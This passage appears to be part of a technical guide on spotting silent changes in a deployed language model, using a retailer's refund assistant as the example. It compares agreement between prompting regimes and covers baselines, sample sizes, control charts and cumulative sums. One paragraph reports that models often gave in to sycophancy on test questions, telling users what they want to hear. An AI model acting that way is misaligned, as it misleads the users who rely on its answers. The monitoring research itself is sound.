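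Platanios, Blum and Mitchell found that classifier errors were not independent in their own data. They used classifiers from NELL, a system that learns facts from web pages. Each classifier decided whether a phrase such as "Monongahela" belonged to a category such as "river". The classifiers relied on different evidence, including the adjectives and verbs that occur with the phrase, and NELL's developers had worked to keep their errors independent. Across 15 categories, the three-classifier formula missed the true error rates by 2.82 percentage points on average, and some of its estimates were impossible values. The rates of joint errors differed from those predicted under independence by about eight times the predicted rate on average, so many joint errors must have been far more common than predicted.

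The three researchers therefore also tried a method that does not assume independence. With three classifiers, this leaves six unknowns (three individual error rates and three joint ones) but only three pairwise agreement rates, so infinitely many solutions fit. Their method picks the solution with the least dependence between errors. Its estimates of the true error rates were off by an average of 0.49 points with four NELL classifiers. On a harder task, matching brain scans to passages of a story, they were off by an average of 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four.

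This method would not help the retailer in the example with new weights. Independent errors at rates of 9.0, 17.6 and 13.2 per cent reproduce the three agreement rates exactly, so the method would choose that solution and report no dependence. Preferring the least dependent solution is reasonable for classifiers that use different evidence, but it is a poor starting point for regimes that all run on the same weights.

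Logical constraints can supply some of the missing information. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses rules such as "one item cannot belong to two mutually exclusive classes". If the classifiers' answers break such a rule, at least one answer must be wrong. The retailer could include pairs of requests that differ only in the number of days since delivery. If the assistant approves the later request and denies the earlier one, it has made a mistake on at least one of them, even if all regimes agree on both. But an assistant that misreads 30 days as 14 would pass this test, because it would never approve the later request while denying the earlier one.

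Another option is to compare different models, whose agreement can track accuracy closely when most of them are correct. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports a test of how well models read the direction of symbols on eye charts. Across eight combinations of model and mode, agreement with the majority answer correlated with accuracy at 0.998. One combination matched the majority on 97.2 per cent of symbols and was correct on 97.0 per cent, while another matched it on 44.2 per cent and was correct on 43.0 per cent. On one chart, however, the models shared a tendency to answer "right", which was also the correct direction, so they could agree and be correct without reading the symbols properly.

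A second model also helps detect confident mistakes, which a model's own uncertainty does not reveal. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, run the first model's answer through a second model and measure how improbable the answer is under the second model. This only works for mistakes that the two models do not share.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

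Research on image classifiers is more hopeful. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same type of network twice and counted how often the two copies disagreed on new, unlabelled images. The disagreement rate was close to e, the error rate of each copy. In principle it could have been anywhere from zero, if the copies made identical mistakes, to 2e, if they never erred on the same image.

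Jiang and colleagues trained copies of a network on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the copies differed in both their training images and their starting weights, the average test error was 33.6 per cent and the average disagreement was 34.8 per cent. The figures were 33.7 and 30.7 per cent when only the starting weights differed, and 33.5 and 30.2 per cent when only the order of the training images differed.

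Jiang and colleagues' explanation rests on calibration, which means that the probabilities match how often the answers are right. Their proof also covers repeated samples from a single model, so it applies to repeat agreement. If a regime is calibrated, the disagreement rate between its runs equals its error rate. For example, when "deployed" approves requests with probability 0.7, two runs give different answers with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 per cent. Calibration means that 70 per cent of these requests deserve approval. A run therefore wrongly denies 0.7 × 0.3 of them and wrongly approves 0.3 × 0.7, for an error rate of 42 per cent.

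If a model approves each request with 70 per cent probability, independently on each run, two runs will disagree on about 42 per cent of requests. The error rate could still be anywhere from 30 per cent, if every request deserves approval, to 70 per cent, if none does. Disagreement between runs is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate. At temperature zero, a model that always repeats itself would appear to make no mistakes.

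Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. They show that the expected disagreement is the error rate that the model's own probabilities predict. To verify that prediction, an operator has to check calibration on the data in question, which requires labels, and with labels the operator can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues list this problem among their caveats, though they suggest that calibration may be safe to assume for data like the training data.

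Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration on one dataset holds on another. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds images of the same ten classes from a different source. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose, even on the CIFAR-10 images, and was markedly worse on CINIC-10. The estimate is therefore least trustworthy when disagreement is high, which is when an operator would want to use it.

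The objection is stronger against the explanation than against the observation that disagreement tracks error. In the same experiments, test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, which calibration does not explain. Jiang and colleagues also found that the two were roughly equal for many shifts between photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, with three clear exceptions among their pre-trained networks. So disagreement often follows error in image classifiers, but there is no way to tell without labels whether a new case is an exception.

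The retailer faces an even greater difficulty because these experiments change the images and keep the networks fixed, whereas a silent change alters the model and leaves the questions the same. Even if the retailer had checked calibration in spring, the result would apply to the spring model, and a silent change may invalidate it.

### Agreement on old and new questions

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, avoid assuming that disagreement equals error. They look at how agreement changes between familiar data, for which they have labels, and new data, for which they do not. Earlier research had found that many collections of models show a straight-line relationship between accuracy on the two kinds of data, after a transformation called the probit, Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent:

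Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = slope × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + intercept

Finding the line that relates accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data normally requires labels for the new data. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy follows such a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks follows one with nearly the same slope and intercept. An operator can therefore fit the line to agreement on the two datasets, without labeling the new data, and use it to estimate accuracy on the new data from known accuracy on the familiar data.

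For CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected to imitate CIFAR-10, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. It predicts that a network with 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 will have about 81.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. The line fitted to true accuracies predicts 80.6 per cent.

Over eight datasets where the relationship held, the better of Baek and colleagues' two methods was off from the true accuracy by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on average. Treating agreement itself as the accuracy was off by 2.6 to 9.0 points. The relationship broke down for images of cancer tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras, where the method was off by about 5 points. In both cases the agreement figures did not form a line either, so an operator would have had some warning. The two lines matched only for neural networks.

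The method needs at least three models whose mistakes differ enough. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested whether copies of one large pre-trained model, each given a little further training, meet this requirement. They did when each copy started with a different random final layer. When the copies differed only in the order or selection of their training examples, they agreed with each other almost as often on new data as on familiar data, even though their accuracy had fallen. The estimates were therefore less accurate. For the image model CLIP on distorted photographs, the average relative error was 14.6 per cent with random final layers, 37.0 per cent with different orders and 35.9 per cent with different selections.

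Prompting regimes probably resemble the copies that agree too much, because they share every weight and differ only in the text and tools around the model. The 2024 study also found the method unreliable for saved versions of a language model used without further training, which is how the retailer uses its model. Neither result tests prompts directly, but both make it risky to treat high agreement between regimes as evidence of high accuracy. On language tasks, the method worked well for models that had different pre-training and were then trained further on the task, so different models are a better source of varied mistakes than different prompts.

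Even with varied mistakes, the method has a different purpose from the retailer's. It estimates how a known model will perform on new requests from its accuracy on labelled ones. After a silent change, the old accuracy figure no longer applies, so the retailer would have to run the labelled requests again. Scoring those answers would already show whether the model had become worse at them.

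## Choosing the regimes and the questions

When an operator has no labelled requests, its choice of regimes largely determines which changes it can detect. A change shows up as disagreement only if it affects the compared regimes differently. It may affect only one of them, as when an edit to the system prompt leaves the "bare" regime unchanged, or it may affect both, but one more than the other. New weights can be detected only if they affect one regime more than another, because every regime runs on them.

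The table applies this rule to the refund assistant. "Should move" means the change reaches only one regime of the pair. "May move" means it reaches both but could easily affect them unequally. "Should stay" means it reaches both in the same form, with no particular reason to expect it to affect them differently.

| Change | Agreement, deployed and reworded | Agreement, deployed and bare |
|---|---|---|
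| Edit to the system prompt | Should stay | Should move |
| Edit to the lookup tool | Should stay | Should move |
| New weights or quantization | May move | May move |
| Lower default reasoning effort | May move | May move |

These are only expectations, and they all assume that the change alters some answers in the probe set. A new rule about lost parcels will not change agreement if no question concerns a lost parcel. An expectation of "should stay" can also fail, as it did when the manager's instruction to refer every request raised agreement between "deployed" and "reworded" by overriding the small effects of wording. If a database team renames a field in the order records, the script that pastes records into the "bare" message may also pick up the new name, and the change would then reach both regimes.

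The last row depends on whether the retailer's requests specify a reasoning effort. If none do, a lower default affects all three regimes. If the script for "bare" sets a fixed effort, the lower default doesn't affect "bare", and agreement between "deployed" and "bare" should change.

The pair "deployed" and "bare" is most dependable for detecting edits on the retailer's side. The retailer could find many of those more easily by saving its system prompt and tool definitions every day and comparing the files. Agreement is more useful for detecting changes that don't appear in those files, such as a fault in the database behind the tool. For new weights, the retailer has to hope that they affect one regime more than the other.

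### Narrowing down the cause

If agreement with "bare" falls while "deployed" and "reworded" still match as often as before, the likely cause is something that only "bare" lacks. That could be the system prompt or the tool, and the table doesn't show which. A fourth regime, "prompt-only", can separate them. It has the system prompt but no tool, and a script pastes the order record into the message.

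| Change | Agreement, deployed and prompt-only | Agreement, prompt-only and bare |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to the system prompt | Should stay | Should move |
| Edit to the lookup tool | Should move | Should stay |

New weights and a lower default reasoning effort are also hard to tell apart, since both can change the agreement between every pair of regimes. The retailer can add a copy of "deployed" with its reasoning effort fixed at the current default. The copy and the original are equivalent at the start, so their excess disagreement should be close to zero. It would rise if the default were lowered, because only the original would change, whereas new weights would affect both.

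If new weights change only how the model follows a long system prompt, the effect can still look like an edit to that prompt. If the saved files show no edit, the change probably came from the provider.

Different models can also respond differently to the same pair of regimes. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) compared three leading models under four scaffolds, from a plain chatbot to a prompt that asked the model to help users check its answers. Coders rated 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffold each came from. The checking prompt raised one model's rating for helping users check answers to the top of the scale but had no measurable effect on another's. A pair of regimes that a retailer has found to be sensitive may therefore lose its sensitivity when the provider replaces the model.

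### What the regimes can vary

An operator who calls a model through an API can vary almost everything except the weights. A user of a chat product can vary much less, because the provider puts a hidden system prompt before every message.

| Difference between the regimes | Change it is best placed to show | Operator | User of a chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | New weights that react to wording | Can run it | Can run it |
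| Answer format | New weights, new formatting instructions | Can run it | Can ask for a format |
| Direct answer or step-by-step reasoning | New weights, new reasoning defaults | Can run it | Can ask for steps, or use a thinking menu if there is one |
| Tools on or off | Edits and faults in tools | Can run it | Only if the product has a switch |
| System prompt or scaffold | Edits to the prompt or the scaffold's code | Can run it | Cannot run it |

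The exposure rule explains the chat user's difficulty. Every regime the user can build inside the product contains the hidden prompt, so an edit to that prompt affects every regime. The user can get around this by using the API as the second regime, as in the comparison of Grok's web page with its API, but the two routes may also differ in filters, settings or model version.

**Paraphrases** are the easiest regimes to write, but they keep the same system prompt, tools and weights, so they are most useful as a control. If "deployed" and "reworded" still agree with each other but both differ from "bare", wording is not the cause of the difference. In *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) reworded prompts for ten tasks and measured how far the replies moved, using the cosine distance between embeddings, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the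 same direction. The average ranged from 0.42 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.65 for GPT-Neo, a much older type of model. All nine models are now old, and the distances include ordinary sampling variation, so the figures are of historical interest only.

Their procedure for checking paraphrases is still useful. They reviewed the prompts by hand, filtered them with grammatical rules and discarded versions whose embeddings lay too far from the original. Even so, the paraphrase in their paper's opening example changes the request. One version requests "a brief explanation" of a scan for a junior physician, and the other asks the model to "walk me through" it as if for a medical trainee. The second invites a longer answer for a less experienced reader. The answers to two such prompts would always differ for a good reason, which would make a real change in the model harder to detect.

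The answer format can have a large effect on a model's scores. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put 220 questions to five models twice, once with answer options and once without. On questions that test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the models resisted it in 33.7 per cent of multiple-choice answers and 53.3 per cent of open answers. On general-knowledge questions, they answered 85.4 per cent correctly with options and 76.2 per cent without. The effect also varied by model. On the sycophancy questions, the two formats' scores differed by 2.9 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 32.9 for Claude Opus 4.6.

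Some of that gap may come from the scoring, since a script read the multiple-choice answers while a judge model marked the open ones. A retailer that compares two formats has the same problem, because a change in the judge would affect only one format's scores. It is safer to require the same format for the final line in both regimes and vary the format elsewhere, for instance by giving the policy as a table in one and prose in the other.

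**Step-by-step reasoning** had a small effect on average scores in a test of 200 questions. Gringras added an instruction to reason first, keeping the system prompt and answer options the same, and accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points across five models. Individual answers may have changed more than these averages show. Step-by-step answers are still worth comparing with direct ones, because a short stretch of reasoning can hide drift that is obvious in direct answers.

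**Switching tools off** exposes tool faults only if the model uses the tools when they are on. In the same study, one scaffold offered a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, but the models called a tool in only 24 per cent of the runs with the necessary records (3,517 of 14,441). In the other runs, a broken calculator could not have changed the answer. The retailer should therefore record how often the model looks up an order in the "deployed" regime. That count may reveal a change that the answers don't, since a model that stops calling the tool may keep giving plausible answers.

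### How far regimes differ when nothing has changed

**Different scaffolds** can disagree a great deal from the start. The main experiment in *Safety Under Scaffolding* covered six leading models, four sets of safety questions and 60,112 scored replies. Gringras compared a direct call with three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the second scaffold, a copy of the model criticises the first answer, which the model may then revise. In map-reduce, the model splits the task into parts, answers each separately and combines the results.

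For each model and set of questions, Gringras calculated the gap between the highest and lowest shares of safe answers across the four configurations. The average gap was as follows.

| Model | Average gap across four configurations (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (three question sets only) | 6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 17.3 |
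| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.7 |

Much of this comes from map-reduce. Over all models and questions, the direct call gave 75.9 per cent safe answers, ReAct 75.1, the critic 75.0 and map-reduce 68.6. Gringras traced the messages inside map-reduce and found that half of the original questions contained marked answer options but only 8 of the 423 messages to the workers did, so the workers were answering a different question. Restoring the options recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4.

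The instructions inside a scaffold can matter more than its structure. In another test, Gringras kept the number of calls at four and changed only how insistently the prompts told the model to check for bias. The mildest version kept accuracy on a set of bias questions within 4 points of that for direct answers. The most insistent version lowered accuracy for every model, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 points for Mistral Large 2. An operator that uses a second scaffold as a regime therefore has to save the scaffold's internal prompts along with its code.

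Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found similar differences in ability. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran 139 of them on five models, with three attempts at each task, using three scaffolds: ReAct, a team of planner, actor and rater, and a planner followed by an executor. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 points, while for GPT-5.5 the gap was 6. ReAct also had a different set of tools from the other two, so the scaffold alone may not explain all of the larger gap.

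The 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a fault in the software that packaged messages for the provider. The fault mostly affected the two planning scaffolds. If the failed runs count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus on the harder tasks shrinks from 28 points to 14, because the planning scaffolds had been ahead. On the easier tasks, where ReAct was slightly ahead, the same fault widened the gap from 3 points to 13. These are gaps in accuracy, not agreement rates, but they illustrate the exposure rule. A fault that affects only some scaffolds changes the gap between them, and whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on which scaffolds were ahead without the fault.

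Scaffolds can also change which model looks best. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated how consistently two scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. Their coefficient works much like a correlation, and a value of 1 means that the scaffolds rank the models alike. Across nine benchmarks, it ranged from 0.15 for web-browsing tasks to 0.85 for reproducing scientific results. The estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95 per cent interval for the lowest value runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Starace also cites Ndzomga's study of 33 scaffolds, in which scores shifted but the order of the systems stayed stable.

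A low coefficient is partly an advantage for monitoring. Suppose a provider silently replaces one model with another. If two scaffolds would rank the old and new models differently, the replacement affects the two regimes differently, and agreement between them may change. If the scaffolds rank models alike, the replacement is more likely to affect both regimes in the same way.

Two regimes can have similar average scores and still answer many questions differently. Gringras also used a set of two-option factual questions about AI as a control. Map-reduce lowered the score on this set by only 0.8 points, yet 30.9 per cent of the verdicts switched between right and wrong. About 16 per cent must have switched to wrong and 15 per cent to right. Gringras reports no repeated runs of one configuration, which would have shown how much of this was chance. The temperature was zero for every model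 that allowed it, which should have reduced the noise. Hardy and colleagues likewise estimated an 84 per cent probability that scaffolds differ more than models do in which tasks they help with. An operator that compares only the average scores of two regimes would miss these differences, so it should compare the answers question by question.

Two errors in Gringras's study show how a comparison of scaffolds can produce false disagreement. In the first, a script that looked for a single capital letter read the pronoun "I" as option I. One agent framework tended to reply at length and another with one letter, so the error created a gap of 48 points between them, which fell to 15 after the script was fixed. In the second, 2,000 replies recorded under Gemini 3 Pro had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Gringras discarded them. The retailer should save the raw replies from each regime with the model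 name the provider returns, and read a sample of the mismatches before trusting the rate.

All this favours regimes that differ in one part and give the model the same information. "Prompt-only" meets that condition. Map-reduce is a poor choice because it withholds part of the question from the workers, so it would disagree with "deployed" even if the model had not changed. Those disagreements would also leave fewer matches for a real change to break.

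### Fixed questions and live questions

The retailer can compare its regimes on a fixed probe set or on the requests customers send each day. With a fixed set, the questions cannot cause a change in agreement, as long as they stay fixed. If the lookup tool returns a real order and nobody updates the order's date, a probe about shoes bought ten days ago eventually becomes a probe about shoes bought 45 days ago. The right answer would then change from "approve" to "deny" with no change in the model. To prevent this, the retailer needs test orders whose dates move forward with the calendar, or a fixed date for the assistant to work from.

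A fixed set also ages, so a fault that affects only newly launched products will go unnoticed.

Live requests reflect current use and need no stored answers. The customer already has a reply from "deployed", so the retailer only has to send a sample of the same messages through "bare" and count the matches. Estimating excess disagreement takes two runs under each regime, which means three extra runs per sampled request. If the assistant can take actions such as issuing refunds, the extra runs need copies of its tools that record each action without carrying it out. Otherwise, a second run of "deployed" might refund the customer twice.

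The main drawback of live requests is that a shift in what customers ask changes the agreement rate by itself. Suppose "deployed" and "bare" agree on 96 per cent of requests about damaged goods and 75 per cent of requests about late returns. In an ordinary week, four requests in five concern damaged goods, and overall agreement is 91.8 per cent. After Christmas, half of the requests concern late returns, and overall agreement drops to 85.5 per cent even though neither regime has changed.

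Such shifts can also make a system perform worse even though the model has not changed. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied 192 cases in which the prompts a model received differed from those in its training. Some cases compared earlier prompts with later ones, and others compared groups of users or regions of the world. They trained 81 models on 4.68 million real prompts and tested them on 57,600. Even moderate shifts went with an average performance loss of 73 per cent relative to models trained on the new kind of prompt, which is a demanding standard. A general commercial model that serves many kinds of user may well lose less. The study did not compare prompting regimes, so it cannot show how far an agreement rate would move.

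The retailer can remove part of the effect by calculating agreement separately for each type of request and combining the rates in fixed proportions. With proportions of four to one, the figure after Christmas would still be 91.8 per cent. The method does not help with new types of request, or with existing types whose requests have become harder.

Running both kinds of question helps tell the causes apart. If agreement falls on live questions but stays level on the fixed set, the customers' questions have probably changed, though a fault that the fixed set doesn't cover would produce the same pattern. If agreement falls on both, the retailer should look for a change in the system.

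### Near-tied questions

A small change in the model will alter few answers to easy questions. If the model under the "deployed" regime approves one request 95 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent of the time, the same small shift against approval might lower the first figure to 92 per cent and the second to 38. (Both are a shift of 0.5 in the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of approval.) Near-tied questions, on which a regime splits almost evenly between two answers, therefore reveal small changes with fewer runs. They are noisier, but in this example the larger shift outweighs the added noise. The monitoring method B3IT, which compares a model with its own earlier answers, relies on such questions, called "border inputs".

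The questions need more care when the comparison is between regimes. Suppose "deployed" approves a request half the time and "bare" always approves it. Single runs then match half the time, and an edit that raises the approval rate under "deployed" to 70 per cent also raises agreement to 70 per cent. If "bare" approves only half the time, the same edit leaves agreement at 50 per cent, because a run that is equally likely to approve or refuse has an even chance of matching any other run. Excess disagreement still rises, from 0 to 0.04. For the raw agreement rate, the best questions get almost evenly split answers under the regime that a change is likely to affect and consistent answers under the other.

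To find near-ties, the retailer can run several hundred past requests ten times each under "deployed" and keep those that split seven to three or closer. Some requests that aren't near-ties will pass by luck. For example, one with a true approval rate of 90 per cent has about a 7 per cent chance of passing. The retailer should therefore discard the selection runs and measure the chosen requests again. It should also repeat the search from time to time, since near-ties will fall on different requests when the model changes.

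Near-tied questions are deliberately unrepresentative. Most customers' requests are not near-tied, so a 15-point drop in agreement on these questions might correspond to a drop of a fraction of a point on ordinary requests. Mixing them into the main probe set would make the overall agreement rate hard to interpret, so each set needs its own rate.

### What a plan costs

The sample plan below runs four regimes once a week: "deployed", "reworded", "prompt-only" and "bare". Each ordinary question gets two runs per regime, the minimum for calculating repeat agreement, and each near-tied question gets ten. "Deployed" and "reworded" need two calls to the model for each answer, one in which the model requests the order record and one in which it reads the record and replies.

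| Question set | Questions | Runs per regime | Answers per week | Requests to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 2 | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Near-tied | 50 | 10 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 250 | | 3,600 | 5,400 |

Suppose each request uses 3,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, at an assumed price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The weekly bill is about $38. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per request, billed as output, the bill rises to about $92. Searching 500 past requests for near-ties takes another 10,000 requests, which cost about $70 without reasoning.

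Adding a scaffold can take more requests than adding a prompt. The map-reduce runs that Gringras traced used 723 requests for 150 questions, almost five per answer. As a fifth regime in this plan, map-reduce would add 900 answers and more than 4,300 requests a week, nearly doubling the total.

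## Setting a baseline and deciding when to raise an alarm

An agreement rate moves a little from day to day even when nobody has touched the system. Before the retailer can tell whether a low figure is unusual, it needs a baseline, which is a record of how the rate behaves when nothing has changed. It should work in this order:

1. Freeze the questions, the regimes, the rule for matching answers and, if a model does the matching, the judge's version and prompt.
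2. Run every regime for at least one full week, at different hours, and store every raw reply.
3. Calculate the average agreement rate for each pair of regimes and how much it varies from day to day.
4. Choose a threshold, and write down who does what when the rate crosses it.
5. Start monitoring.

The retailer should set the threshold before monitoring begins, because anyone who sets it after a suspicious week can adjust it to fit what they already believe. A change during the baseline period widens the apparent range of normal values and hides later changes. The retailer should therefore plot the baseline days in order, check the provider's changelog and its own saved files, and start the baseline again if the rate jumps partway through.

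### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Above temperature zero, random sampling alone can make answers vary. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical answers, but they often don't.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to batch size. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Batches grow as more customers use the server, and batch size affects the order in which the chips add the numbers used to calculate each token's probability. A busy server can therefore calculate slightly different probabilities from a quiet one. If two tokens are nearly tied, this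 can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the open model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With modified software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The modification slows the server (42 seconds instead of 26 in a test on a smaller model), and a customer can't install it on a provider's machines.

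Batch size may not be the only reason a model's replies to the same prompt vary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* divides the number of distinct replies to a prompt by the number of runs. At temperature zero, the result was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini, called through an API, and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B, run locally with a batch size of one. Each prompt had 20 or 30 runs, so identical replies would have given 0.03 to 0.05. Something other than batch size therefore probably affected the local model. The study is small, with two models and 125 short prompts, and it counts any difference in wording as a new reply.

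Even at temperature zero, a model's answer can change between runs. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) reports how consistently each of four models identified faulty lines of code over 13 runs. Depending on the model and dataset, 42 to 87 per cent of cases got at least two different answers.

Hardware and routing add to the variation, because a provider may spread requests over machines that behave differently. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues found that the model Kimi K2 triggered a change alarm at nearly every check when hosted by DeepInfra, but at none when hosted by its developer, Moonshot. A retailer using a host as unstable as DeepInfra was then would get a very wide baseline, and its monitor would miss all but the largest changes.

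### Measuring normal variation

The baseline should cover a full week in case the model behaves differently at busy times. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, asked a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no long-term trend but attribute about 20 per cent of the variance in the average scores to daily and weekly cycles. They suspect server load is the cause but could not test this with their data.

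The evidence for the cycles is weaker than that figure suggests. Tschisgale and Wulff found six significant peaks, but they tested nearly 90 frequencies, each against its own 5 per cent threshold, so noise alone would produce about four. Their advice to spread measurements evenly over a full week is still sensible, because it requires no extra measurements.

The next step is to work out how much the rate should vary by chance. The usual binomial formula for the standard error of a percentage, √(p(1 − p)/N), gives 1.8 percentage points for 400 questions and an agreement rate of 85 per cent. This is too wide for a fixed probe set, because it includes the luck of which questions the retailer happens to draw, and a fixed set contains the same questions every day. If a(x) is the probability that two regimes agree on question x, the correct formula is:

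standard error = (1/N) × √( Σ a(x)(1 − a(x)) )

Suppose the regimes always agree on 70 per cent of the 400 questions and agree half the time on the other 30 per cent. The average is again 85 per cent, but agreement can vary on only 120 questions, and each contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the sum. The standard error is √30 / 400, or 1.4 points.

Accuracy also varied less than the binomial formula predicts in repeated runs of a memory system for agents. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of the same 1,540 questions at temperature zero, averaging 78.3 per cent correct. The formula gives a standard error of 1.05 points, so six runs would typically span 2.7 points from lowest to highest, but these spanned 0.84.

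The corrected formula assumes that chance affects each question separately. If all of Tuesday's requests go to hardware different from Monday's, many answers may shift together, and the rate will vary by more than 1.4 points. The retailer should also calculate the standard deviation of its daily rates during the baseline period and use the larger of the two figures. Fourteen days give only a rough estimate, typically off by about a fifth.

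### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose the retailer wants to detect a fall in agreement from 85 to 80 per cent by comparing one window of questions before a possible change with another after it. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of questions per window is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

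The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. The difference d is 0.05, and V depends on whether the two windows use the same questions.

If the retailer uses fresh questions in each window, V is the sum of the two variances, 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.2875, and it needs about 900 questions per window. If the retailer uses the same questions in both windows, only those whose result changes affect V. For example, if 8 per cent change from agreeing to disagreeing and 3 per cent do the reverse, V is 0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05² = 0.1075, and about 340 questions are enough.

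| Questions | Turn to disagreeing | Turn back | V | Questions per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh each time | | | 0.2875 | about 900 |
| Same, few results change | 8% | 3% | 0.1075 | about 340 |
| Same, many results change | 15% | 10% | 0.2475 | about 780 |

Reusing questions saves little if many answers change by chance, as the last row shows. Running each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. If the retailer used only the 200 ordinary questions in its weekly plan, and ran them once before the change and once after, it would detect the fall in the middle row slightly more than half the time.

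### The problem with daily testing

These calculations cover a single comparison. A retailer that tests every day at the 5 per cent level risks a false alarm each time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 per cent.

Li measured this problem in the monitor that checks for changes in a judge model. A standard test, repeated at the 5 per cent level after each new score, raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of simulated runs on assistant replies and 67 per cent on summaries. Each run had about 240 tests, which would have made a false alarm almost certain if the tests had been independent, but each test reused most of the data from the one before.

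One remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of tests. With one test a day for 30 days, each test would use a level of 0.17 per cent. But the retailer would have to fix the number of tests in advance, and it wants to keep monitoring for as long as it uses the assistant.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

Engineers who monitor factories face the same problem and usually ask how long a monitor runs, on average, before its first false alarm. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, call this the average run length. The retailer might accept one false alarm a year and then choose the method that detects real changes fastest.

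The simplest method is a Shewhart control chart, which raises an alarm when a value falls more than a fixed number of standard deviations from the baseline average. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) applies such charts to groups of interacting AI agents. The retailer's 400 questions have a baseline of 85 per cent and a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so limits of three standard deviations are 80.8 and 89.2 per cent. If the daily rates follow a normal distribution, a false alarm occurs about once every 370 days. If the retailer has underestimated the standard deviation by a fifth, a false alarm occurs about once every 60 days.

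After a fall to 80 per cent, the daily rate would be below the lower limit on about seven days in ten, so the chart would probably raise an alarm on the first or second day. After a fall to 83 per cent, the alarm would take 17 days on average, because the chart checks each day's rate separately and doesn't take runs of slightly low days into account.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the shortfalls. Each day the retailer takes the amount by which the rate is below 85, subtracts an allowance, and adds the result to the running total, which it resets to zero whenever it would become negative:

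Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (85 − rateₜ) − 0.7)

The allowance of 0.7 is half a standard deviation, so small dips do not accumulate. The alarm threshold is 7, or five standard deviations. With a second sum to track rises, false alarms occur about once in 470 days, less often than with the chart. The method still detects a fall to 83 per cent in only about six days. In this invented week, every rate is within the chart's limits, but the sum crosses the threshold on day 6.

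| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate (%) | 85.5 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.25 | 82 | 83 | 82.5 |
| Cumulative sum | 0 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.65 | 5.95 | 7.25 | 9.05 |

On a weekly schedule, the same six measurements would take six weeks. A retailer that pays refunds automatically may prefer to run a smaller set every day rather than a large one every week.

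### E-values

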